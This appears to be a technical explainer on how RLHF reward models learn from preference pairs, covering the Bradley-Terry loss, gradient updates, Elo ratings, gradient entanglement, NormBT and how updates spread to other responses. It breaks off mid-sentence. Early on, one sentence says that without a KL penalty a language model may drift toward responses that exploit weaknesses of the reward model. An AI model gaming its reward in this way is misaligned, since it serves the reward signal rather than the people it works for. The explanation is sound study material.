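# How reward models learn from sampled preference pairs, and what they converge to

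## How a reward model is trained on pairs of responses

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. A higher reward should mean that whoever supplied the training data would consider the response better. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for adjusting language models to people's preferences. They usually train a reward model on comparisons rather than handwritten rewards. They show a person or an AI model two responses to the same prompt, record which one the judge prefers, and fit the reward model to many of these choices.

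Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. Classical reinforcement learning needs no second step, because the environment comes with a reward, such as the score in a video game. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a tactful refusal, so in RLHF the reward model supplies the missing number. The third step looks for the language model π that maximises

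average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response that π writes, and r(x, y) its reward. The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from a reference model π₀, usually the language model as it stood before this step, and the positive number β sets how much the movement costs. Without the penalty, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, the language model may drift towards responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

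### Collecting preference pairs

To make one data point, a developer samples two responses to a prompt from a language model and asks a labeller which is better. The two responses form a preference pair, with the one the labeller prefers marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The labeller chose GPT-4's response, but the label does not record whether this was because of the correct name or the careful advice.

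Developers vary this procedure. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data, so the team processed all the pairs from a prompt together instead. Other developers ask for a graded answer, for example on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert they commonly reduce it to a binary label before training. He also points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong. The labellers who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

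### Why developers ask for comparisons

People use scales such as 1 to 10 inconsistently, though scores seem simpler to ask for and would give the reward model a number to imitate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. It also tested both kinds of data without human error, fitting one reward predictor to comparisons and another to each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the true rewards varied so much in scale that predicting them directly was hard. On the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

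AI judges can also agree more when they compare responses than when they score each one separately. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two AI judges assess six candidate responses to each of 300 situations. When the judges scored each response separately on two traits, they agreed on which of two candidates was better 74.6% of the time. When they compared each candidate with a human-written response, agreement rose to 87.7%. Separate scores were already more reliable for overall quality, so the advantage of comparing depends on what the judge assesses.

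Comparisons have drawbacks too. When responses are judged side by side, small differences in tone or style count for more than they should, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found with AI judges, and the resulting preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A binary choice also doesn't record how strong a preference is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) contrast a response that corrects an obvious spelling error with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so the choices don't show that the second correction matters far more. They propose asking labellers how much they would pay for the better response, which took roughly 6 to 10% longer per item. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. The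 test favours the first model, since it was trained on the quantity being predicted, but it does show that the amounts contain information the choices lack. Binary comparisons are still the usual training data.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

To learn numbers from choices, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all reward models rest on one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every item i has a positive strength p(i), and item i beats item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as e raised to a reward, and dividing top and bottom by the first strength, gives

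P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The quantity inside the brackets, the reward of one response minus the reward of the other, is the gap. Papers often call it the margin. Christiano and colleagues liken the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

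Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The gap between A and each of the others is 1, and σ(1) = 0.731, so A beats each of them in 73.1% of comparisons. B and C have equal rewards, so each wins half of the comparisons between them. With a gap of 2, the better response would win 88.1% of comparisons, and with a gap of 5, 99.3%.

The formula is an assumption about how labellers choose. People sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers pick at random in 10% of cases, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Most later reward models use the formula without this adjustment.

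Training looks for rewards that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Under the model, a labelled pair has probability σ(gap), where the gap is now the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns a maximisation into a minimisation. The loss for one pair is then

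loss = −log σ(gap) = log(1 + e^(−gap))

and the training loss is its average over the dataset. In the example, a label of "A over B" costs 0.31 under the true rewards, and the rarer label "B over A" costs 1.31. A new model that gives all three responses the same reward pays 0.69 either way.

This procedure is logistic regression, the standard way to fit the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, applied to the gap between the two responses' rewards. The dataset seldom shows a probability such as 73.1% directly. As Whitfill and Slocum note, most real datasets contain just one comparison of any two responses, so a reward model has to infer probabilities by pooling information from many different pairs.

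### Only differences matter

Adding 100 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves the gaps at 1, 1 and 0, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change. The same holds if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, because they then produce identical preference probabilities.

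A reward of 3 therefore means little on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the loss, which compares responses to the same prompt, gives no direct information on whether a response is good in absolute terms. A response with reward 3 to one prompt may be worse than a response with reward 1 to another. Developers who want a fixed zero have to choose it. OpenAI, for example, shifted the InstructGPT reward model so that responses written by its labellers had an average reward of 0. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), one such constraint per prompt is enough in a plain Bradley-Terry model if a chain of comparisons links all the items. Unlike the zero, the scale is not arbitrary, because doubling the rewards in the example would raise A's predicted win rate from 73.1% to 88.1%.

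### Explicit and implicit reward models

So far, r could be any function that maps a prompt and response to a number. In practice, developers build it from a language model in one of two ways.

An explicit reward model adds a single linear layer to the language model. The language model reads the prompt and response and computes a vector, the representation h(x, y), usually taken at the last token. The added layer multiplies each entry by a learned weight and sums the results:

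r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here u is the vector of learned weights. The gap between the two responses' scores equals u · (h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)), so if the representations h stayed fixed, training would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two representations. Usually training changes the whole network along with u.

An implicit reward model needs no added layer. Its reward comes from the probability that the language model π gives to the response, relative to the reference model π₀:

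r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from the penalised objective of RLHF. For a given reward function, the language model that maximises this objective was already known to be π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives the formula above plus β log Z(x). This term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, and it can be left out. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

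In the three-response example, if the reference model writes each response a third of the time and β is 1, the best language model writes A with probability 0.576 and B and C with probability 0.212 each. Its implicit rewards are 0.547, −0.453 and −0.453, which are the true rewards 1, 0 and 0 shifted down by 0.453. With a small β, the same gap in rewards requires a far larger change in probabilities. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 means that the ratio of A's probability to B's must be about 22,000 times what it is under the reference model.

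Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that they differ only in how they compute the reward.

### Three distributions behind the data

A preference dataset reflects three separate probability distributions:

- The response distribution gives the probability that a language model writes each response to a prompt.
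- The comparison distribution gives how often each pair comes up for comparison, whichever response wins.
- The preference distribution gives, for each prompt and pair, the probability that the labeller prefers the first response.

In the simplest procedure, the response distribution determines how often each pair is compared. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing a prompt, then two independent responses, then a label from the preference distribution. Suppose the language model writes A, B and C equally often and the developer discards draws of two identical responses. Each of the three possible pairs then makes up a third of the comparisons. If A is chosen over B 73.1% of the time, "A chosen, B rejected" makes up a third of that, or 24.4% of the dataset, and "B chosen, A rejected" makes up 9.0%.

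In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive two quantities from such records. The pair's weight in the comparison distribution, 33.3%, is the sum of the two shares. The preference probability, 73.1%, is the first share divided by that sum.

Each distribution can change while the other two stay fixed, as the pair A and B shows:

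| What changes | How often the language model writes A, B, C | Share of comparisons that pit A against B | How often A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33% | 73.1% |
| Labellers with a stronger taste for A | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33% | 90% |
| A developer who favours the pair A and B | 33%, 33%, 33% | 80% | 73.1% |
| A language model that favours A | 80%, 10%, 10% | 33% | 73.1% |

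To keep each pair's share of comparisons at a third, as in the last row, the developer has to sample until all three responses have appeared and then show each pair equally often. Independent draws from the new language model would pair A with B in 47% of comparisons and B with C in only 6%. Real projects also choose pairs deliberately. For instance, Christiano and colleagues sent people the clips on which several reward predictors disagreed most.

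The three are easy to confuse because papers use similar terms for different things. Rafailov and colleagues use "human preference distribution" for the probabilities of winning a comparison, which is the sense used here. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), an annotator's "implicit preference distribution" is a distribution over single responses, whose logarithm equals the reward up to a constant. The distinction also affects results, because *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO's outcome does not depend on how responses are sampled only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

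Suppose training draws the pair A and B with the label "A over B" and takes one step to reduce the loss. How does that step change the rewards of A and B? Why do the sampled pairs determine what the model learns, and how quickly? After many such steps, do the learned rewards reproduce the preference distribution that produced the labels?

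## What one update does to the two responses in a pair

A reward model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes in small steps. At each step, a program computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased on its own. It then subtracts η times each entry from the corresponding parameter, where η is a small positive number called the step size or learning rate. Developers usually average the gradient over a batch of pairs before taking a step. Each pair adds its own term to that average, so we can start with a single pair.

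### The gradient and the error weight

The parameters affect the loss of a pair only through the gap. By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of two factors: how the loss changes with the gap, and how the gap changes with the parameters. The sigmoid has the derivative σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of −log σ(gap) is −σ(1 − σ)/σ, or −(1 − σ). This gives

gradient of the loss = −(1 − σ(gap)) × gradient of the gap

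and a step against the gradient changes the parameters by

η × (1 − σ(gap)) × gradient of the gap

The factor 1 − σ(gap) is the error weight. The model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(gap), so the error weight is the probability it gives the opposite label. The error weight is 0.881 at a gap of −2, where the model ranks the two responses opposite to the label, 0.5 at a gap of 0, and 0.119 at a gap of 2. If the gradient of the gap is the same for both pairs, a pair at −2 moves the parameters 7.4 times as far as a pair at 2.

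The error weight keeps growing towards 1 as the ranking gets worse, even though the sigmoid itself is steepest at a gap of 0. This happens because the logarithm in the loss divides the slope of the sigmoid by σ. If a developer instead squared the difference between 1 and the predicted probability, the gradient would include the slope without that division, and a badly misranked pair would hardly change the model. At a gap of −5, the factor multiplying the gradient of the gap would be 0.013, compared with an error weight of 0.993.

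### One free reward per response

The simplest possible reward model is a table with a separate number for every response. Raising the chosen response's number by 1 raises the gap by 1, raising the rejected response's number by 1 lowers it by 1, and no other number matters. One update therefore does this:

- the chosen reward rises by η × error weight
- the rejected reward falls by η × error weight

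If the three responses A, B and C all start with a reward of 0 and η is 0.1, the label "A over B" raises A's reward to 0.05 and lowers B's to −0.05, while C's stays at 0. If the same label comes up again, the error weight has fallen to 0.475, so A's reward rises by 0.0475 and B's falls by the same amount.

Chess players know this rule as the Elo rating system. The winner's rating rises in proportion to the predicted probability that the winner would lose, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount (*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, 2024). Arpad Elo's updates correspond to a step size of 16 or 32 points (*Re-evaluating Evaluation*, 2018). With 32 points, a favourite with a 73.1% predicted chance of winning gains 8.6 points for a win and loses 23.4 for a defeat. Elo points measure the same quantity as reward in a different unit, with a reward gap of 1 equal to about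 174 points. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) concludes that, since the step size is a learning rate, one can choose it by testing which value predicts results best.

The match is exact only for the version of Elo now in common use, which turns rating differences into probabilities with the sigmoid. Elo originally used the normal curve. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that the gradient for the normal-curve model has an extra factor that varies with the rating difference, and Elo's original rule leaves this factor out.

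### Averaging over noisy labels

A beats B in only 73.1% of comparisons, so now and then the label will be "B over A", and the update will push the two rewards the other way. Call the true probability that A wins p, and the model's prediction q = σ(r(A) − r(B)). With probability p the label is "A over B", and r(A) rises by η(1 − q). With probability 1 − p the label is "B over A", and r(A) falls by ηq. The average change is

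p × η(1 − q) − (1 − p) × ηq = η(p − q)

The expected change in A's reward is the step size times the true preference probability minus the predicted one. B's reward changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.731, the numbers are:

| Current gap, r(A) − r(B) | Predicted probability that A wins | Change in r(A) after "A over B" | Change in r(A) after "B over A" | Average change in r(A) |
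|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | +0.050 | −0.050 | +0.023 |
| 1 | 73.1% | +0.027 | −0.073 | 0 |
| 2 | 88.1% | +0.012 | −0.088 | −0.015 |

The average update widens the gap when it is too small and narrows it when it is too large. At the true gap of 1, the average update is zero, although each single update still moves the rewards. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that changing a pair's label from "A over B" to "B over A" multiplies its gradient by −e^gap. At a gap of 1, the update for "B over A" is therefore 2.72 times as large as the update for "A over B" and points the other way. But the label "A over B" is 2.72 times as common, so the updates cancel on average.

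At the true gap, the updates cancel only on average. A typical update still moves A's reward by about 0.044, nearly as much as the first update from equal rewards. With a constant step size, the rewards keep fluctuating around the right values.

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) studied this behaviour on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the responses of two language models. Elo's predicted win rates were right on average over time, and the theory guarantees this for any sequence of results as long as the ratings stay bounded or grow slowly. With the largest step size, the average error approached zero fastest, but the loss was highest. Shrinking the step size over time made the ratings much smoother, but the average error approached zero more slowly.

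With more than two responses, a reward stops drifting when its gains and losses balance over all its comparisons. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proves that when updates average over all the pairs, Elo ratings are stationary exactly when every player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If A meets B and C equally often and wins 73.1% of the time overall, its predicted probabilities of beating them must add up to 1.462, twice 73.1%. That condition alone does not fix each probability, since 80% against B and 66.2% against C would satisfy it, as would 73.1% against each.

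### When responses share parameters

Unlike a table of separate rewards, a reward model built from a language model can estimate the reward of a response that nobody has compared, because all responses share the same parameters. For the same reason, a step that raises the chosen reward generally changes the rejected reward too, and the two rewards don't have to move in opposite directions as they do in a table.

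Let a be the gradient of the chosen reward, the list of how fast it rises with each parameter, and let b be the same for the rejected reward. The gradient of the gap is a − b, so the update adds η × error weight × (a − b) to the parameters. To first order, meaning for steps small enough that the gradients hardly change along the way, any reward changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this update. (The inner product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and sums the results. A vector's inner product with itself, |a|², is its squared length.) Therefore

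change in chosen reward ≈ η × error weight × (|a|² − a·b)

change in rejected reward ≈ η × error weight × (a·b − |b|²)

change in gap ≈ η × error weight × |a − b|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so to first order the update widens the gap unless a and b are identical, in which case the gap doesn't change. The update isn't guaranteed to raise the preferred response's reward or to lower the other's. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived these equations for the log-probabilities in DPO and named the effect gradient entanglement. They point out that the usual reward-model loss has the same general form.

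The outcome depends on how the inner product a·b compares with the squared lengths of a and b. If a·b is smaller than both, the chosen reward rises and the rejected one falls. If it lies between them, both rewards fall when the rejected response has the longer gradient, and both rise when the chosen response does. The chosen reward cannot fall while the rejected one rises, because that would shrink the gap between them. In the table of free rewards, a and b each have a single entry of 1, in different places, so a·b is 0 and the two rewards move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

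Both rewards fall in the following small example. In it, the language model inside an explicit reward model stays fixed, so training changes only the weights u of the added linear layer. The reward is u · h, so its gradient with respect to u is the representation h. The chosen response has the representation (1, 0) and the rejected one has (2, 0). The first entry could measure flattery, in which case the labeller preferred the less flattering response.

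Start with u = (0, 0), so that both rewards are 0 and the error weight is 0.5. The gradient of the gap is (1, 0) − (2, 0) = (−1, 0). With η = 0.1, the update changes u to (−0.05, 0). The new rewards are

chosen: −0.05 × 1 = −0.05

rejected: −0.05 × 2 = −0.10

Both rewards have fallen, and the gap between them has grown from 0 to 0.05. The model can score the less flattering response higher only by putting a negative weight on flattery, and this lowers the chosen response's reward too because that response also contains some flattery. With the opposite label, both rewards would have risen. These figures are exact because the reward of a linear layer with fixed representations is linear in u. Razin and colleagues use the same calculation for any response, including ones outside the pair. The response's reward changes by η × error weight × the inner product of two vectors, which are the response's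 representation and the chosen representation minus the rejected one.

The shared fall in reward doesn't affect the comparison within the pair, which depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It can affect how the model compares either response with others, and in an implicit reward model it means the language model becomes less likely to write the preferred response.

The guarantee about the gap covers only a small step on one pair. In a batch, the other pairs also change the shared parameters, and their effect can outweigh the pair's own contribution and shrink its gap. With a deep network and a large step, the gradients may change so much during the step that the first-order formula no longer describes the result.

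### Update size and the distance between representations

In the linear layer, the gradient of the gap is the difference between the two representations, so the length of the loss gradient is exactly

error weight × |h(chosen) − h(rejected)|

Two pairs with the same gap, and so the same error weight, can therefore produce updates of very different sizes. The pair whose representations are further apart produces the larger update. This doesn't happen with free rewards, because every pair is then equally far apart.

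Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, argue that this scaling distorts the training of reward models. A full reward model also updates the language model underneath the linear layer, and for those parameters the relation needs an assumption. A small change to the network's parameters shifts the representation of each response. For the language model's part of the gradient, what counts is the difference between the shifts of the chosen and the rejected representation, multiplied by u. Xie and colleagues assume that this difference is at most a constant L times the distance between the representations. In other words, two responses that the network represents almost identically must also react almost identically when its parameters change. Under that assumption,

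length of the full gradient ≤ error weight × √(1 + L²|u|²) × |h(chosen) − h(rejected)|

This is an upper bound. The linear layer's exact contribution gives a lower bound, because the full gradient is at least as long as its component for u. Together, the two bounds keep the update roughly proportional to distance as long as L and the length of u are moderate. The assumption could fail for two responses whose representations coincide even though the network computes them differently.

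Measurements suggest it holds fairly well in practice. Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between the length of the gap's full gradient and the distance between representations. It was 0.928 for Gemma-2b-it, a small Google language model. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.682 at the start of reward-model training and 0.932 after some training.

To separate distance from error, they also sorted pairs into bins by gap. Pairs in the same bin have nearly the same error weight, yet the gradient norm (the gradient's length) still grew with distance within each bin. So distant pairs do not get larger updates merely because the model ranks them less accurately.

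The scaling affects some kinds of data more than others. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, groups its pairs into Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. On average, the two responses were closest together in Reasoning pairs, which also had the smallest average gradient norm, and much further apart in Safety and Chat pairs. A typical Safety pair contains a refusal and an attempt to answer a harmful request, and the two texts have little in common. In one of the Reasoning category's coding pairs, both responses give a program for finding the largest prime factor of a number. The programs differ by a single letter, which makes the rejected one test the wrong variable for primality. The coding pair produces a much weaker update than the Safety pair, although a reader would consider the difference between its responses just as decisive.

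### NormBT

Xie and colleagues propose to correct for this with a modified loss, NormBT. It multiplies the loss of each pair by

μ / (|h(chosen) − h(rejected)| + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distances seen in training and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A pair at the average distance keeps a weight of about 1, and a pair at half that distance gets a weight of about 2. The program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the model cannot lower its loss by pushing representations apart to shrink the weight. After each batch, the new μ is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the batch's average distance. This keeps the weights near 1 as the scale of the representations drifts. Dividing by the raw distance instead, without μ, cut Gemma's average accuracy on RewardBench from 73.6% to 67.8%.

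The main experiments trained reward models on 80,000 preference pairs from either Unified-Feedback or Skywork-Reward-Preference. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Language model and training data | All categories, usual loss | All categories, NormBT | Reasoning, usual loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
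| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The average gains are modest, between 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points, and most of them come from Reasoning. Results vary in the other categories. For example, Llama trained on the Skywork data lost 2.2 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety. When models trained with the usual loss and with NormBT ranked a pair differently, NormBT's advantage was clearest where the two responses' representations were close together, as the explanation predicts.

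Xie and colleagues searched broadly for the best learning rate for the usual loss, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain NormBT's gains. They also repeated the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. NormBT raised the average score by 1.46 ± 0.61 points and the Reasoning score by 5.16 ± 2.13.

Three other baselines change the error weight rather than the effect of distance. One requires the gap to exceed the difference between the two responses' ratings, another multiplies the loss by that difference, and the third, label smoothing, softens the labels. On Unified-Feedback, all three averaged below NormBT with both language models. Only multiplying by the rating difference beat the usual loss, and only with Gemma, by 0.3 points.

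Two other remedies did less for Reasoning than NormBT. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces reward models' poor performance on new inputs mainly to an excessive spread in the lengths of their representations. It proposes a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each batch towards zero. In Xie and colleagues' test with Gemma, this penalty left the RewardBench average at 72.2% and Reasoning at 74.4%. Capping the length of the gradient, a standard precaution against extreme steps, raised Reasoning to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain. Capping does not reweight individual pairs, so part of NormBT's benefit may come from limiting large steps in general.

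Further tests mostly favoured NormBT. Accuracy rose from 57.9 to 59.0% on RM-Bench, from 30.1 to 34.2% on RewardBench-2 and from 50.8 to 51.3% on Preference Proxy Evaluations. But accuracy on RM-Bench's coding pairs fell from 50.2 to 50.1%, even though the benchmark is built around subtle differences and close pairs of programs are the standard example of the problem. Xie and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model, used as the judge, gave NormBT's picks higher scores.

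All of this evidence comes from language models with two to three billion parameters, trained for one pass with stochastic gradient descent. Many developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Adam would change the overall length of the steps, but distant pairs would still contribute more than close ones within a batch. It is still unknown how large NormBT's gains would be with Adam.

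### What NormBT equalises

NormBT is designed to make the prediction error determine the strength of an update. For the linear layer with fixed representations, it does this for the length of the gradient but not for the change in the model's prediction. Let d be the distance between the chosen and rejected representations. Under the usual loss, the gradient has length error weight × d, and one step widens the reward gap by η × error weight × d². Dividing the loss by d makes the gradient's length equal to the error weight, but one step still widens the gap by η × error weight × d.

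Compare the pair from before, with representations (1, 0) and (2, 0), with a pair at (1, 0) and (5, 0). The distances are 1 and 4. Suppose that u starts at (0, 0), so that both gaps are 0, and that η is 0.1 and μ is 1:

| Weight on each pair's loss | Gradient length at distance 1 | Gradient length at distance 4 | Growth of gap at distance 1 | Growth of gap at distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (usual loss) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
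| 1/d (NormBT) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 1/d² | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

NormBT reduces the advantage of the distant pair from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4. Dividing by the squared distance would make the gap grow equally for both pairs, but the closer two representations are, the further the parameters would have to move to separate them. For a pair at distance 0.01, the gradient would have a length of 50, and a step that large would change the rewards of many other responses. Dividing by the distance itself is a compromise between equal parameter changes and equal changes in the gap. Xie and colleagues tried other measures of similarity in place of the distance, such as the angle between the two representations, and these did worse. Those tests do not show which power of the distance works best.

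### Is the scaling a flaw?

In any logistic regression, the gradient for one observation is its prediction error times its input vector, so for the same error, a longer input vector produces a larger update. In a reward model with fixed representations, the input vector is the difference between the representations of the two responses. Pairs whose representations are farther apart therefore produce larger updates, and this is not specific to language models or preferences.

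The usual loss gives distant pairs more influence, which also makes statistical sense because they contain more information about u. Suppose u has a single entry, which is either 0 or 1. A pair at distance 0.1 then has a gap of 0 or 0.1, so the probability of the label is 50% or 52.5%, and it would take thousands of labels to tell these apart reliably. At distance 2 the probability is 50% or 88.1%, and a few dozen labels would be enough.

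If some u reproduces the true preference probabilities, the expected update at that u is zero for each pair separately, whatever positive weight the pair's distance gives it. The usual loss and NormBT would therefore arrive at the same rewards with unlimited data that determine u. With limited data, the usual loss would generally estimate u more precisely, because in this setting maximum likelihood gives the most precise estimates when samples are large.

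Real reward models depart from this ideal in ways that support Xie and colleagues' argument. Training often stops after a single pass, before slow-moving pairs have caught up. And no setting of the parameters is likely to fit all the preferences, so fitting some pairs better can mean fitting others worse, and the pairs' weights affect which errors remain. Close pairs are harder to fit because the reward gap cannot exceed the length of u times the distance between the two representations. A gap of 5 for the one-letter bug, at a distance of 0.1, would require u to have a length of at least 50, unless training also moved the representations apart. In effect, training with the usual loss starts out favoring similar rewards for responses with similar representations, which is sensible for paraphrases but wrong for a correct program and a nearly identical one with a bug.

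NormBT is therefore best understood as a choice to give close pairs more weight, since the dependence on distance is not an error in the Bradley-Terry loss. Whether this helps depends on why the pairs are close. Xie and colleagues distinguish difficult pairs, in which a small change in the text makes a real difference to quality, from near-duplicates whose labels are mostly noise. NormBT increases the weight of both. Their training data contained relatively few near-duplicates, because people had curated the collections and a filter had removed pairs with identical ratings. They warn that on noisier data the same weights could amplify the noise.

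## How an update on one pair changes the rewards of other responses

An update on the pair A and B can also change the reward of C, a response the labeller did not see. With a and b again as the gradients of the chosen and the rejected reward, and c as the gradient of C's reward, the first-order rule gives

change in C's reward ≈ η × error weight × (c·a − c·b)

The reward of c rises if c has a larger inner product with a than with b, and falls if it has a smaller one. This holds for any response c, including responses to other prompts.

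In a table of separate rewards, both inner products are 0 and C's reward stays the same. In a neural network, the two inner products would be exactly equal only by coincidence, so nearly every update changes nearly every reward, if only slightly. The label "A over B" contains no information about C, so C's reward can move in the wrong direction.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the influence of one training example on another into three factors: prediction gap, similarity and normalisation. For a preference pair, the prediction gap corresponds to the error weight. Similarity measures how similarly the two examples depend on the parameters. Normalisation matters because probabilities must sum to one, so raising some lowers others. It affects implicit reward models, whose rewards come from probabilities, but not explicit ones.

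The first-order rule describes a single small step. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to all of DPO training by assuming that the gradients of the log-probabilities keep their initial values. Each gap is then a linear function of the change in the parameters, and DPO becomes a logistic regression whose input for each pair is a − b, computed once at the start. The assumption is an idealisation, since the gradients change as the model learns.

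### Explicit reward models

Razin and colleagues used the first-order rule to find out why explicit and implicit reward models generalise differently. To keep the formulas simple, they assumed that the representations stay fixed and training changes only the last layer. For an explicit reward model, the rule is then exact, as in the flattery example:

change in another response's reward = η × error weight × h(other) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

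Suppose a prompt asks whether a statement is true, and the labeller prefers "Yes" to "No". Each response's representation has two entries, shown in the table below. If u starts at (0, 0), the error weight is 0.5. The chosen representation minus the rejected one is (2, 0), so with η = 0.1 the update changes u to (0.1, 0).

| Response | Representation | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (chosen) | (1, 0.2) | +0.10 |
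| "No" (rejected) | (−1, 0.2) | −0.10 |
| "Absolutely" | (0.8, 0.5) | +0.08 |
| "Nope" | (−0.9, 0.4) | −0.09 |
| "I can't say" | (0, 1) | 0 |
| "Yes, without any doubt" | (3, 0) | +0.30 |

"Absolutely" gains nearly as much as "Yes", although they share no words, because the formula depends on responses only through their representations. The gain depends on a representation's length as well as its direction, which is why the last response gains three times as much as the chosen one. The distance effect that Xie and colleagues describe also applies to other responses, since a pair whose representations are far apart changes u more and therefore moves every other reward more.

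Whether this spread is helpful depends on the representations, which come mostly from pretraining. A label on one response carries over to its paraphrases if the representations group responses by meaning, but to others with the same tone if they group responses by tone. Reward models can also inherit preferences from the language model they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treated the difference between the log-probabilities of two base models, Llama and Gemma, as an implicit reward. This reward mirrored how reward models built on the two differ in valuing words about agency and communion.

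### Implicit reward models

An implicit reward model bases a response's reward on the probability a language model assigns to it. The language model computes this probability one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a representation of the text so far and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights per token, to get a score for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

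With fixed representations, training changes only the unembedding matrix. Razin and colleagues show that the change in another response's reward is then

η × error weight × β² × (S(chosen) − S(rejected))

to first order. To compute S(chosen), one pairs every token of the other response with every token of the chosen response. Each pair of tokens contributes the inner product of the representations of the text before them, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. S(rejected) works the same way. The coefficient is the sum of three parts:

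- 1 if the two tokens are identical, and 0 otherwise
- minus the probability of each token in the other token's context
- plus the inner product of the two contexts' next-token probabilities

The coefficient lies between −2 and 2. It is positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, especially if each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms.

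Take the same prompt, and suppose the language model answers "Yes" with probability 0.4, "Absolutely" with 0.4 and "No" with 0.2, treating each as a single token. The last part of ρ is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. The coefficient is

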